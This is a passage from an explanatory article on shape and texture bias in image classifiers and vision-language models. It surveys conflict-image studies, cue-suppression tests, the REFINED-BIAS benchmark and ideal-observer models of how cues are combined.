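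Later training can also undo the preference for shape. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, one CLIP model's shape bias dropped from 60% to 32%. The model still named one of the two cues in about 83% of the 1,200 images, but its shape answers fell from roughly 600 to 320, and texture answers made up the difference.

In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help train small vision networks without any captioned images. They tested two methods. In the explicit version, the language model turned a written description of each category into a list of numbers, and training rewarded the vision network for placing two images close together when their categories' lists were similar. In the implicit version, they put part of a language model between the vision network and its final classifier. On conflict images made from a smaller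 version of ImageNet, ordinary networks mostly chose texture, and both kinds of guidance moved the choices markedly toward shape. This is some evidence that the relations among concepts in human language favor the cues people use, though the study covers only small classifiers.

The highest shape-bias scores come from image generators. Researchers can use a generator as a classifier by checking which category's caption best accounts for a picture. In *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023), Imagen scored 99%, Stable Diffusion 93% and Parti 92%, all within the range of individual people (92% to 99%). The noise used in training such generators may explain much of the effect, because noise destroys fine texture before it destroys outlines. Gavrikov and colleagues point out that training an ordinary ResNet on images with similar noise also raises its shape bias sharply. The high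 scores therefore don't establish that a model has to understand objects as people do in order to draw them. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) found that generative models leaned more toward shape than traditional CNNs, but that the choice between shape and texture varied strongly across object categories.

A still simpler method uses data from event cameras, which record only changes in brightness, so their output consists largely of edges. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained an ordinary CNN both to classify photographs and to match the predictions of a network trained on event-camera data. Its choices on conflict images moved close to people's, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 73.9% to 69.7%, and to 53.5% when it learned from the other network's predictions alone. A human-like shape bias can therefore come from billions of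 images, from noise or from a network trained mostly on edges, and the score alone does not distinguish between these causes.

Small differences between studies deserve little weight, because studies calculate the score differently and the images have flaws. For example, *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports the median of the scores for each category instead of pooling all the answers. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows that style transfer can leave traces of an object's shape in the texture, and *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing texture from the background raises the score.

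### Vision-language models

Most of the vision-language models that Gavrikov and colleagues tested pass the output of a CLIP image encoder to a language model, which writes the answer. The researchers tested the models on the 1,200 conflict images in two ways. In one, they asked a multiple-choice question, "Which option best describes the image?", and listed the 16 categories. In the other, they asked for a short description, which a separate program matched to the nearest category.

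| Model | Shape bias, multiple choice | Shape bias, description | Multiple-choice answers that match either cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 73.8% | 67.7% | 72.3% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 68.3% | 73.2% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 64.1% | 63.2% | 82.3% |
| Qwen-VL Max | 62.4% | 69.7% | 85.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 59.2% | 64.0% | 82.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 56.0% | 66.2% | 73.8% |
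| GPT-4V | 47.9% | 53.6% | 69.8% |

Most of the models chose shape more often than texture, but none came near the human shape bias of 96%. Larger language models did not reliably score higher. GPT-4V, which many considered the strongest model at the time, had the lowest multiple-choice score. It also declined to answer about 10% of the questions, but the shape bias excludes refusals because they count as neither shape nor texture.

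The language model helps determine whether shape or texture decides the answer. Gavrikov and colleagues compared 11 of the models with their own image encoders, used as classifiers, and found that the models' shape bias ranged from 9.5 points below their encoders' to 7.4 points above. The encoder's output must therefore contain information about both cues. In the three models whose answer probabilities the researchers examined, nearly all the probability usually went to a single option. The second most probable option seldom matched the other cue. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the top two answers included both the shape and the texture category only 17.7% of the time. A person hesitating between "cat" and "elephant" would find both plausible, even if they gave the same final answer as the model.

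### Prompts that shift the preference

Because these models take instructions, researchers can repeat the 2018 control experiment on them. Gavrikov and colleagues replaced the neutral question with "Identify the primary shape in the image" or "Identify the primary texture in the image". The texture wording usually changed the answers more than the shape wording, which suggests that the models already used shape by default. The researchers then had another language model write new prompts, check the resulting scores and try again. The best prompts moved the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 as low as 49% and as high as 72%, compared with 68% under the neutral question, while the share of images in which it recognized either cue barely changed. The search used the test images, so it doesn't show that the prompts would work equally well on other images.

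Instructions also only partly change how much people favor shape over texture, and their range is higher than the model's. With the prompt that favored shape most, InternVL-Chat 1.1 had a shape bias of 72%, about the same as the 70% for people who were trying to ignore shape.

Changing the images affected shape bias much more than changing the wording of the prompt. Visual noise, which damages texture, raised LLaVA-NeXT 7B's shape bias from 59% to as much as 89.5%. Cutting the images into squares and shuffling them, which damages shape, lowered it to 8.4%. Both changes also reduced accuracy. Some shift of this kind is reasonable, because a damaged cue is a less reliable guide to what the object is.

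A model's shape bias therefore depends on the question and the image. Its default is fairly stable, since LLaVA-NeXT 7B's score varied only between 59.2% and 60.2% across five neutral versions of the multiple-choice question. A fuller description would give both the default and the range that instructions can produce. A model that names texture when asked about texture can use both cues, so its usual shape answers reflect a choice between them. If no instruction changes a model's answers, the experimenter can't tell from those answers alone whether it lacks the information or fails to act on the request.

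In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) investigated that last ambiguity with seven other conflicts. They put two objects side by side, one above the other, or one partly in front of the other. They also combined the coarse pattern of one image with the fine detail of another, wrote the name of one object across a picture of another, and mixed images by color channel and by two mathematical components. They tested open-weight models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families and collected ten human answers for each image.

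Prompts controlled some of these preferences almost completely. When asked a neutral question, the four main models followed the written word in 7% to 43% of the answers that matched a cue. Targeted prompts raised this to more than 98%. But prompts raised the choice of the foreground or background object to at most 76%, and they hardly affected the choice among color channels. Probes of the models' internal states identified the left, right, top, bottom, object and text cues with 96% to 99% accuracy at their best layers, but reached at most 86% for foreground and background and 49% for color. Prompts thus tended to fail for the cues that the probes identified less accurately.

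Poor access to information was only part of the cause. When the researchers put five worked examples in the prompt instead of an instruction, models often described the rule correctly and then didn't follow it. They identified the rule "follow the text" in 74% to 100% of their explanations but chose the text in only 3% to 35% of their answers.

To overcome the limits of prompts, the researchers left the model unchanged and trained 32 extra inputs, called steering tokens, which enter the image encoder alongside the image patches. In the two models they tried, the tokens steered the choice toward foreground or background objects 97% to 99% of the time, compared with 68% for the best prompts. The tokens did not give full control over color. Because they alter the encoder's representation of the image, their success shows that the model can be steered but doesn't show what it would do by default.

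The same experiment suggests that larger models won't necessarily settle at the human value. The preference for the pictured object over the written word rose from 29% in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 96.5% in the largest, passing the human figure of 67.5%. No model's preference for the coarse pattern over fine detail exceeded 61%, compared with 79.5% for people.

None of the seven conflicts sets shape against texture. As of December 2026, no published study appears to give a shape-texture score for the current frontier models, so we don't know whether they now match people on this test.

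### What a forced choice can establish

Each answer in these experiments shows which cue the model favored, but not by how much. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues illustrate this with a model that gives one cue a probability of 51% and the other 49% on every image. It always picks the first cue, so its bias is 100%, although it is almost undecided. They also measured how evenly each model divides its probability between the cues, and found that real models are usually far from undecided. Even so, a confident answer doesn't mean that the other cue has a small weight.

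Suppose the avocado shopper, who gives softness a weight of ⅔ and darkness a weight of ⅓, calls a fruit ripe when the weighted total exceeds 5. A pale, soft fruit with darkness 2 and softness 8 has a total of 6, so the shopper calls it ripe. A dark, firm one with darkness 8 and softness 2 has a total of 4, so the shopper calls it unripe. Both answers follow softness, and a set of such fruit would yield a "softness bias" of 100%. A second shopper who gave softness a weight of 95% would show the same bias. But if the experimenter makes the color cue stronger than the softness cue, with darkness 10 and softness 4, the first shopper's total is 6 and the answer follows color to "ripe", while the second shopper still answers "unripe".

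A shape bias of 96% does not mean that shape gets 96% of the weight in a model's decisions. Nor does it measure how much the model depends on a cue when nothing contradicts it, so Kihara and colleagues describe their result as a shift in preference, not a reduction in the network's reliance on texture. The 2018 experiment established that people usually chose shape over texture, while four CNNs usually chose texture, at the cue strengths that style transfer happened to produce.

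## Problems with conflict images and the tests that replace them

The finding that CNNs favor texture rests on one set of conflict images and one formula, and later studies found faults in both. Some of these faults are large enough to reverse a network's score. Researchers responded with two other kinds of test. One weakens a single cue in an ordinary photograph, and the other shows each cue by itself.

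### Shape inside the textures

The local patterns that style transfer copies can include pieces of recognizable objects. The bottle textures that Geirhos and colleagues used show many bottles crowded together, each with its outline intact, so a network that answers "bottle" may have recognized the shape of a small bottle. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that the textures also carry over color, a third cue.

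*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* tested how well style transfer separates shape from texture. For each category, it compared networks' accuracy on the stylized cues with their accuracy on silhouettes and edge drawings. Accuracy on the stylized shapes correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not with accuracy on silhouettes, so the images convey local contours better than overall form. Accuracy on the stylized textures also correlated with the shape measures, which shouldn't happen if the textures contain no shape.

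The researchers also asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture category of conflict images. The participants correctly named 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures. People can't choose a texture they don't recognize, so the human shape bias of 96% may be partly due to the textures being harder to recognize. Geirhos and colleagues had confirmed that their networks recognized every source picture, but they did so before style transfer combined the pictures.

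### Texture in the background

Style transfer also applies the texture to the whole frame, while the shape occupies only part of it. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) changed the backgrounds and sizes of the 2018 images and tested one ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on them. The last column of the table below is the product of the two columns before it.

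| Change to the conflict images | Shape bias | Images named by either cue | Images named by shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 65.8% | 14% |
| Landscape behind the object | 55.2% | 58.8% | 32% |
| White behind the object | 66.3% | 66.3% | 44% |
| White background, object at 50% size | 87.7% | 57.1% | 50% |
| White background, object at 25% size | 89.1% | 42.7% | 38% |

The same network's score went from strongly favoring texture to strongly favoring shape. Shrinking the object favors shape because halving its width halves the length of its outline but cuts its textured area to a quarter. The network also named the shape in three times as many images once the background was white, so the gain did not come only from fewer texture answers.

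Geirhos and colleagues had also used white backgrounds in the control where they cut textures to the outline of another object, and their networks were still biased toward texture. Wolff and Wolff attribute the difference to contours inside the object, such as the lines of a face. Style transfer preserves some of these contours, but cutting a texture to an outline removes them.

Wolff and Wolff then trained small networks on artificial pictures to find out what drives the preference. Each category consisted of two features on a black background, drawn from three shapes, three textures and four colored circles. At test time, they paired features from different categories and recorded which one the network followed. The networks preferred whichever feature covered more pixels, whether it was a shape, a texture or a color, and swapping the large and small features reversed the preferences. A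 feature also lost influence if its appearance varied or it was missing from some training images. These results are a good reason to control the strength of each cue, but they don't show that networks trained on photographs have no preference. Nothing equalizes the strength of shape and texture in ordinary photographs, and a network may come to favor texture for that reason.

A different test came from studies of children. From about the age of two, a child who learns that a strange object is called a "dax" extends the word to objects of the same shape more readily than to objects of the same size, color or texture. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, gave networks a similar task with three images: an anchor, an image that shared only its shape, and an image that shared only its texture. They took each network's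 representation of the images from just before its final classification step and checked which of the other two was closer to the anchor. Every trial counted as a choice of shape or texture, so no answers were excluded.

With the original backgrounds, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose shape in only 2% of trials. When Tartaglini and colleagues faded the background to white in steps, every model chose shape more often. Against plain white, the ResNet-50 chose shape slightly more than half the time, and the vision transformers did so in 70% to 80% of trials. But an untrained ResNet-50 also preferred shape, possibly because images with the same shape overlapped pixel for pixel.

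To rule out overlap as the explanation, the researchers varied the objects' size and placed them at random positions. All the models still chose shape more often than texture. The researchers then combined 16 unfamiliar shapes with 16 textures. With these objects at random positions, the untrained ResNet-50 performed at chance, while the trained ResNet-50, a vision transformer and CLIP chose shape more often than their untrained counterparts, so training had taught them something about shape that extended to new objects. But this preference for shape was weaker than with familiar objects, and some models favored texture when the objects were large.

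The fading experiment measured closeness between representations rather than naming decisions, but it gave a similar pattern when Tartaglini and colleagues used the original naming procedure. Networks still differed from people, who chose shape even when texture filled the background, possibly because people separate an object from its surroundings before they name it. If networks are worse at that step, they do process images differently from people, but not because they rely on a different cue to the object itself.

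### Icons, ratios and labels

People in the 2018 experiment answered by clicking icons that were silhouettes. Burgert et al. and Tartaglini et al. both suggest that the icons encouraged people to answer by shape, especially if they had noticed both cues and weren't sure which one the experimenter wanted. Neither group repeated the conflict experiment with written labels, so the size of this effect is unknown.

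A separate problem is that the shape-bias formula doesn't measure how often a network recognizes either cue. A network that recognizes the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 8 / (8 + 2), or 80%. A network that recognizes the shape in 80% of images and the texture in 20% gets the same score, though it recognizes each cue ten times as often. The score can also rise while recognition of shape gets worse. When Wolff and Wolff shrank the objects from 50% to 25% of their size, the shape bias rose from 87.7% to 89.1%, but the share of images in which the network named the shape fell from 50% to 38%.

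*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* measured the use of shape without setting it against texture. Each test item is a pair of pictures made from the same 16 square patches, arranged differently to show two animals, such as a wolf and an elephant. A network gets credit only if it names both. The local patterns are identical, so it has to use the arrangement to tell the pictures apart. There are nine animals to choose from, so random guessing succeeds for one pair in 81.

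A standard ResNet-50 classified both pictures correctly in 17% of pairs. A vision transformer trained on labeled photographs did so in 24%, and one of the same size trained with captions did so in 78%, although the two were about equally accurate on ImageNet. Training on stylized images, which had sharply raised ResNet-50's shape bias, hardly improved the anagram score. Much of the rise in shape bias may therefore have come from ignoring texture, with little improvement in recognizing how an object's parts fit together.

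Restricting the labels also affects the results. Suppose a network's most probable answer to a picture is "rabbit" and its second is "cat". The 2018 procedure had no rabbit category, so it would record "cat", which might count as recognizing a cat's shape. With all 1,000 ImageNet labels available, the CNNs tested in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* named 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures in conflict images. With the restricted labels, they named 20% and 30%.

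Restricting models to 16 categories is defensible because people also chose from 16. The effect on the shape bias varies by model. A standard ResNet-50 scored 22% with restricted labels and 19% with all labels. A ResNet-50 with strong adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny pixel changes meant to fool it, scored 74% with restricted labels and 90% with all labels.

### Weakening one cue at a time

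Burgert and colleagues avoided conflicts altogether. Their method, cue suppression, removes or weakens one cue in an ordinary photograph and measures how much accuracy is lost. They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, in five versions:

- the original photograph
- the photograph cut into a 3 × 3 grid of patches and shuffled, to disrupt global shape
- the photograph cut into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled, to disrupt local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts
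- the photograph after a bilateral filter, which smooths away fine detail but keeps strong edges, to weaken texture
- the photograph in grayscale, to remove color

Each of the twenty participants saw only one version of any photograph, shown for a fifth of a second and followed by visual noise. They then clicked either a category name in an alphabetical grid, used instead of the silhouette icons, or a button marked "not clear". For the networks, the researchers summed the probabilities of all the ImageNet labels in each category and accepted an answer only if its total exceeded 50%.

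The table gives accuracy on each altered version as a share of accuracy on the originals.

| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture filter | Grayscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a recent CNN) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
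| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy under the texture filter but only 28% under the finer shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased toward texture. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so the large gap between them must come from training. CLIP was closest to people under every transformation except grayscale, where EfficientNet was slightly closer.

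This disagreement with the 2018 study is partly about definitions. A repeated bottle counts as texture under one definition and contains local shape under the other. Both accounts fit a network that recognizes objects mostly from small regions and makes little use of their arrangement.

### Unequal doses

Burgert and colleagues also measured how much of each cue their transformations removed, and the results undermine the comparison between shape and texture. They scored texture by averaging the variation in brightness within small windows and the amount of fine detail, and shape by averaging two measures of how closely the edges matched those of the original. An untouched photograph scores 1 on both scales. The texture filter left a texture score of 0.52, but the 6 × 6 shuffle left a shape score of only 0.18. Because the shuffle removed much more of the shape than the filter removed of the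 texture, it would be expected to reduce accuracy more.

Dividing the accuracy loss by the amount of texture or shape removed doesn't solve the problem, because it assumes that accuracy falls in a straight line. The basic ResNet-50 lost 20.5% of its accuracy when 48% of the texture was removed and 72.4% when 82% of the shape was removed, so removing a unit of shape still appears to reduce accuracy about twice as much as removing a unit of texture. But in a related test, the network scored 92% with a 2 × 2 shuffle, 55% with 4 × 4 and 7% with 8 × 8. Its accuracy might fall just as steeply under a stronger texture filter.

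The units of the shape and texture scores don't match either. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) moved a picture five pixels sideways and found that its shape score dropped sharply, although its category was just as obvious. Burgert and colleagues cap the texture score at 1, so it doesn't reflect the detail added by the sharp seams that shuffling creates between patches.

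Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of the seams by drawing them on unshuffled photographs. With an 8 × 8 grid, the seams alone lowered the basic ResNet-50's score to 54%, compared with 7% for the full shuffle, so they may explain a good deal of this network's loss, but not all of it. ConvNeXtV2 still scored 91% with the seams and fell to 35% with the shuffle, so its loss came mostly from the rearrangement.

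Jiang and colleagues tried to equalize the doses by measuring how much harder each transformation makes it to tell the categories apart. They described every image with a fixed set of numbers computed without a neural network, and used the unaltered images to find the combinations of those numbers that best separate the 16 categories. They then calculated

J = variation between categories / variation within categories

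damage = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

If J falls from 4 to 1, the damage is 0.75. The researchers weakened texture with Gaussian blur and distorted shape with a smooth warp, each at a range of strengths, and compared accuracy at similar levels of damage. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy under blur than under the warp. This suggests that the CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

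This reversal isn't decisive either, because Jiang and colleagues changed the transformations as well as matching their strength. Gaussian blur softens outlines along with texture. At one typical setting, it left 0.79 of the original on one measure of shape and only 0.57 on the other. The study's measure of damage also depends on where details lie in the image, so it may overstate the harm done by a warp that only moves them, in which case the warps were milder than the transformations they were supposed to match.

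The studies therefore don't establish whether CNNs rely more on shape or on texture. Comparisons between observers under the same transformation are more reliable, because every observer loses the same information. People were more robust than the basic ResNet-50 to all four of Burgert and colleagues' transformations, and the gap was by far the largest for the 6 × 6 shuffle. However, the researchers chose most of the photographs for how confidently a ResNet-50 classified them, so the set favors pictures that such a network classifies well when they are intact.

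Keeping the transformation fixed also lets researchers compare kinds of training data. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from scratch on other types of image. The networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture than networks trained on everyday photographs, and those trained on medical images depended more on color. In a satellite image, a field or residential area often has a characteristic pattern but no characteristic outline. Networks therefore seem to rely on the cues that are informative in their training data, as the weaker, convergent-evolution version of the natural abstraction hypothesis would predict.

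### Showing each cue alone

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* replaces both the images and the score with a benchmark called REFINED-BIAS. It has ten categories that people recognize mainly by shape, such as hourglass and clock, and ten that they recognize mainly by texture, such as strawberry and brain coral. The researchers collected 300 photographs per category. They turned the shape photographs into white contours on a black background. For the texture photographs, they cut patches from inside the object, away from its edges, and rearranged them. Each of the 6,000 images therefore contains one cue instead of two conflicting ones.

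The researchers checked the images with 88 participants, of whom 66 judged REFINED-BIAS and the other 22 judged the original conflict images. Each person completed 100 naming tasks, half on shape and half on texture. Fleiss' kappa measures how much the participants agreed:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where P is how often pairs of people gave the same answer and Pₑ is how often they would do so by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

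| Measure | Conflict images: shape | Conflict images: texture | REFINED-BIAS: shape | REFINED-BIAS: texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among people (κ) | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| People's accuracy | 78% | 42% | 99% | 87% |
| CNNs' average accuracy, all labels | 4% | 21% | 46% | 63% |

The new images are much easier to recognize, and people still did better on shape while CNNs did better on texture. Some of the networks were built to process only small patches of an image, which lowers the networks' average score for shape, and people chose from a short list of categories. Even so, the contrast is some evidence that the original finding was not purely a result of bad images.

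The new score is the mean reciprocal rank. The researchers list all of a network's possible answers from most to least probable and find the position, r, of the correct one. Averaged over N images,

sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ 1/rᵢ

Suppose a network ranks the correct answer first, second and tenth for three shape images. Its shape sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3, or 0.53. If it ranks the correct answer first, fourth and fourth for three texture images, its texture sensitivity is (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 3, or 0.50. Its shape preference is 0.53 / (0.53 + 0.50), or about 52%. A second network whose ranks are all ten times as large (tenth, twentieth and hundredth for shape) has the same preference but sensitivities of only 0.053 and 0.050. Reporting the sensitivities along with the preference shows this difference.

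A standard ResNet-50 was almost equally sensitive to shape (0.56) and texture (0.57). A CNN that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels scored 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture, as expected from its design. The strongly adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose shape bias on conflict images was 74%, scored 0.43 for shape and 0.50 for texture. Its training had made it worse with both cues, which could not be seen from its high shape bias.

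Training on a mix of stylized and ordinary images raised ResNet-50's shape sensitivity to 0.73 and lowered its texture sensitivity to 0.51. The contour and anagram tests require different abilities, so this result only seems to contradict the anagram result. A network can identify an object in a contour drawing from local details, such as the hands of a clock, but it must use the arrangement of the parts to identify an anagram. Stylized training may improve the use of local shape details without improving the use of their arrangement.

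REFINED-BIAS has weaknesses too. Its shape and texture images come from different categories, so its preference score partly compares how well a network recognizes hourglasses with how well it recognizes strawberries. The researchers validated the benchmark by checking that training methods expected to increase the use of shape raised the shape preference. When they substituted categories with less distinctive shapes or textures, the effect was no longer statistically significant for any of those methods. The benchmark therefore measures how well networks can use especially clear examples of each cue, and its results may apply less to objects such as cars or dogs.

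### Preference and reliance

Jiang and colleagues distinguish cue preference (which cue an observer follows when two cues disagree) from feature reliance (how much an observer's success on ordinary images depends on a cue). Correct measurements can show that an observer prefers one cue but relies more on the other.

A network can rely on shape in an ordinary photograph but classify a conflict image by its texture, even if it adds up evidence by the same rule in both. Suppose it needs at least 5 units of evidence for a category to choose it. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the shape supplies 6 units and the fur supplies 4. The network can still recognize the cat without the fur but not without the shape, so it relies on shape. In the conflict image, elephant skin covers both the cat and the background. The larger textured area doubles the evidence from texture to 8 units, against 6 from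 the cat's shape, so the network classifies the image as an elephant.

Redundancy can also make suppression tests and conflict images give different results. If the same network needed only 3 units, it would recognize the cat from either cue alone, and removing one cue wouldn't lower its accuracy. A suppression test would then show no reliance on shape or texture, but a conflict image would still show a preference. This may be why people kept 96.5% of their accuracy when a 3 × 3 shuffle had broken up the objects' outlines. The parts were often enough to identify the object, so this result doesn't show that people make no use of outlines.

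A model can lose about as much accuracy as people do when a cue is weakened and still resolve a conflict between cues differently, as tests of CLIP show. In Burgert and colleagues' suppression tests, its vision transformer came within about three percentage points of people under every transformation. But in Gavrikov and colleagues' tests on conflict images, a CLIP vision transformer favored shape much less strongly than people did.

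## How cue weights are measured

An image that combines a cat's shape with an elephant's texture forces a choice, because no category lies halfway between cat and elephant. With a quantity such as height or position, the answer can fall anywhere between the values the two cues indicate, and where it falls shows how much weight each cue received. Researchers can also compare the answers with those of an ideal observer, a mathematical model that combines cues to minimize expected error.

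### The ideal weights

Suppose an observer estimates where a marker sits on a line from 0 to 1, using a written description and a blurred image. (Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) gave AI models a task of this kind in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*.) The observer's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.05 from the text alone and 0.10 from the image alone. Assume that the errors from the two cues are independent and that each follows a bell-shaped Gaussian curve with a mean of zero.

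Let T and I be the estimates from the text and the image, and let w be the weight of the image. The weights add up to one, so the combined estimate also has no average error:

estimate = (1 − w) × T + w × I

Because the errors are independent, the variance of this estimate is

V = (1 − w)²σ_T² + w²σ_I²

where σ_T and σ_I are the two standard deviations. The variance is smallest where its slope with respect to w is zero:

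−2(1 − w)σ_T² + 2wσ_I² = 0, so w = σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_I²)

The result is simpler in terms of reliability, r = 1/σ², which is one divided by the variance of estimates from a cue alone:

w = r_I / (r_T + r_I) and V = 1 / (r_T + r_I)

Each cue's ideal weight is its share of the total reliability. Here the text has a reliability of 400 and the image 100, so their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The combined variance is 1/500, so the standard deviation is about 0.045. If the text indicates 0.40 and the image 0.50, the ideal answer is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.50, or 0.42.

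The image is the less reliable cue, but it still improves the estimate only if the observer weights it properly. A plain average of the two cues would have a standard deviation of 0.056, which is higher than if the observer ignored the image. The formula also predicts that if more blur doubles the image's standard deviation to 0.20, its ideal weight falls to about 0.06.

Ideal weights depend on the observer's own noise. A model that reads images more precisely than a person should give images more weight, so the two can have different weights and still follow the same rule. To compare their rules, an experimenter has to measure how precise the person and the model are with each cue alone.

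### Vision and touch

In older experiments, people grasped a square while looking at it through a lens that made it appear rectangular, and vision almost entirely determined the shape they perceived. But when people judge the roughness of a surface, vision and touch count about equally. Ernst and Banks (2002) proposed that the reliability of each sense explains both results, and tested this with judgments of height.

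Observers looked into a mirror that reflected a computer display. Special glasses showed each eye a slightly different pattern of dots, so that a horizontal bar appeared to stand out 3 cm from its background. Each observer's right hand was hidden beneath the mirror, with the thumb and index finger attached to two devices that pushed back as if the fingers were gripping a real bar. The experimenters could therefore set the bar's seen height and felt height separately.

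Ernst and Banks first measured each sense alone. Four observers saw or felt two bars for one second each and chose the taller one. One bar was always 55 mm tall and the other varied. The discrimination threshold was the extra height at which observers chose the taller bar 84% of the time. It equals √2 times the standard deviation of a single height estimate, because both bars contribute noise to the comparison. The threshold was about 8.5% of the bar's height for touch and 4% for vision. They then made vision less reliable by shifting the dots in the visual display randomly in depth. At the highest of four noise levels, the visual threshold rose to 20%.

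These thresholds predict the weights, since the ideal visual weight is

w_V = T_H² / (T_V² + T_H²)

where T_V and T_H are the thresholds for vision and touch. The predicted visual weight is about 0.82 with a clean image and 0.15 at the highest noise level.

To measure the actual weights, Ernst and Banks gave observers one bar whose seen and felt heights differed by up to 6 mm and another whose heights agreed. They varied the second bar to find the height, H, at which the two seemed equally tall. With S_V as the seen height of the conflicting bar and S_H as its felt height,

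w_V = (H − S_H) / (S_V − S_H)

For example, if a bar that looks 58 mm tall and feels 52 mm tall seems as tall as an ordinary 57 mm bar, the visual weight is 5/6, or about 0.83.

The measured weights were close to the predictions and shifted from vision toward touch as visual noise increased. The noise level changed randomly from trial to trial, so observers must have adjusted their weights within the one second that each bar was present. They received no feedback, and none of them noticed the conflicts. Their thresholds with both senses together were also close to the ideal. At the third noise level, where vision and touch were about equally reliable, the formula predicts a fall in the threshold by a factor of √2, from about 8.5% to 6%.

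Observers don't need to calculate reliabilities to behave this way. Ernst and Banks suggest that some neurons respond most to particular seen heights and others to particular felt heights. Noise spreads the activity of the visual neurons over a wider range of heights. If the brain multiplies the two patterns of activity, the product peaks closer to the peak of the narrower pattern.

In *Ideal-Observer Models of Cue Integration*, Landy, Banks and Knill (2011) report that many later studies of depth, slant, size and location also found near-ideal weights when conflicts were small, although some did not.

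### Weighting or switching

An average answer of 0.42 doesn't show that an observer combined the text and the image. Another observer might answer from the text alone on a random 80% of trials and from the image alone on the other 20%. The average would also be 0.42, but the variance would be

0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.10² + 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.50 − 0.40)² = 0.0056

The first two terms come from the noise in each cue, and the third term comes from switching between 0.40 and 0.50. A third observer might always use only the better cue.

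| Strategy | Average answer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal weighting | 0.42 | 0.045 |
| Switching at random | 0.42 | 0.075 |
| Text only | 0.40 | 0.050 |

Only the spread of the answers distinguishes weighting the cues from switching between them. Even when the cues agree, the switching observer's standard deviation would be 0.063, or √2 times the ideal.

The spread makes it harder to rule out use of the better cue alone, because 0.050 is so close to 0.045. Scarfe (2022), in *Experimentally disambiguating models of sensory cue integration*, simulated experiments with four ideal observers, a typical number in this field. When one cue was twice as noisy as the other and each response curve came from about 150 trials, the spread distinguished ideal weighting from use of the better cue in only about a quarter of the experiments. Ernst and Banks could clearly separate the two predictions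 for the spread only at the third noise level, and they reported no statistical test of that difference. Their measured weights are better evidence against use of the better cue alone, because both senses influenced the judgments throughout.

A good match between predicted and observed values is also weak evidence. Scarfe found that predictions from the wrong strategy often fitted the simulated data about as well as published studies fitted the ideal formula. Jones (2016), in *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory*, similarly found that quite different strategies often produce similar sensitivity, the ability to tell stimuli apart. An experimenter therefore needs to measure both the average answer under conflict and the spread of answers.

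There is some direct evidence that people mostly combine cues. *Different types of uncertainty in multisensory perceptual decision making* fitted a model in which each participant could either combine cues from two senses or switch between them, and estimated an average switching probability of about 0.2.

Averaging over observers can also create a false gain in precision. Suppose Ana's standard deviation is 0.05 with text and 0.10 with images, and Ben's is the reverse. Each uses only their better cue when both are present, so each has a standard deviation of 0.05. The group average is 0.075 for either cue alone and 0.05 for both together, so the group appears to benefit greatly from combining cues, although neither person combined them. Scheller and Nardini (2023), in *Correctly establishing evidence for cue combination via gains in sensory precision*, found that 80% of the 45 studies they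 screened made comparisons open to this error. In their simulations, it could produce false evidence of combination in up to 100% of experiments. Comparing each observer's precision with both cues to their own precision with their better single cue avoids the error.

### Why conflicts must be small

The ideal weights assume that both cues describe the same thing. If a text puts a marker at 0.40 and an image puts it at 0.80, they probably describe different markers, and an average of the two could be wrong about both. A sensible observer would then stop combining the cues, so the measured weights would no longer reflect reliability alone.

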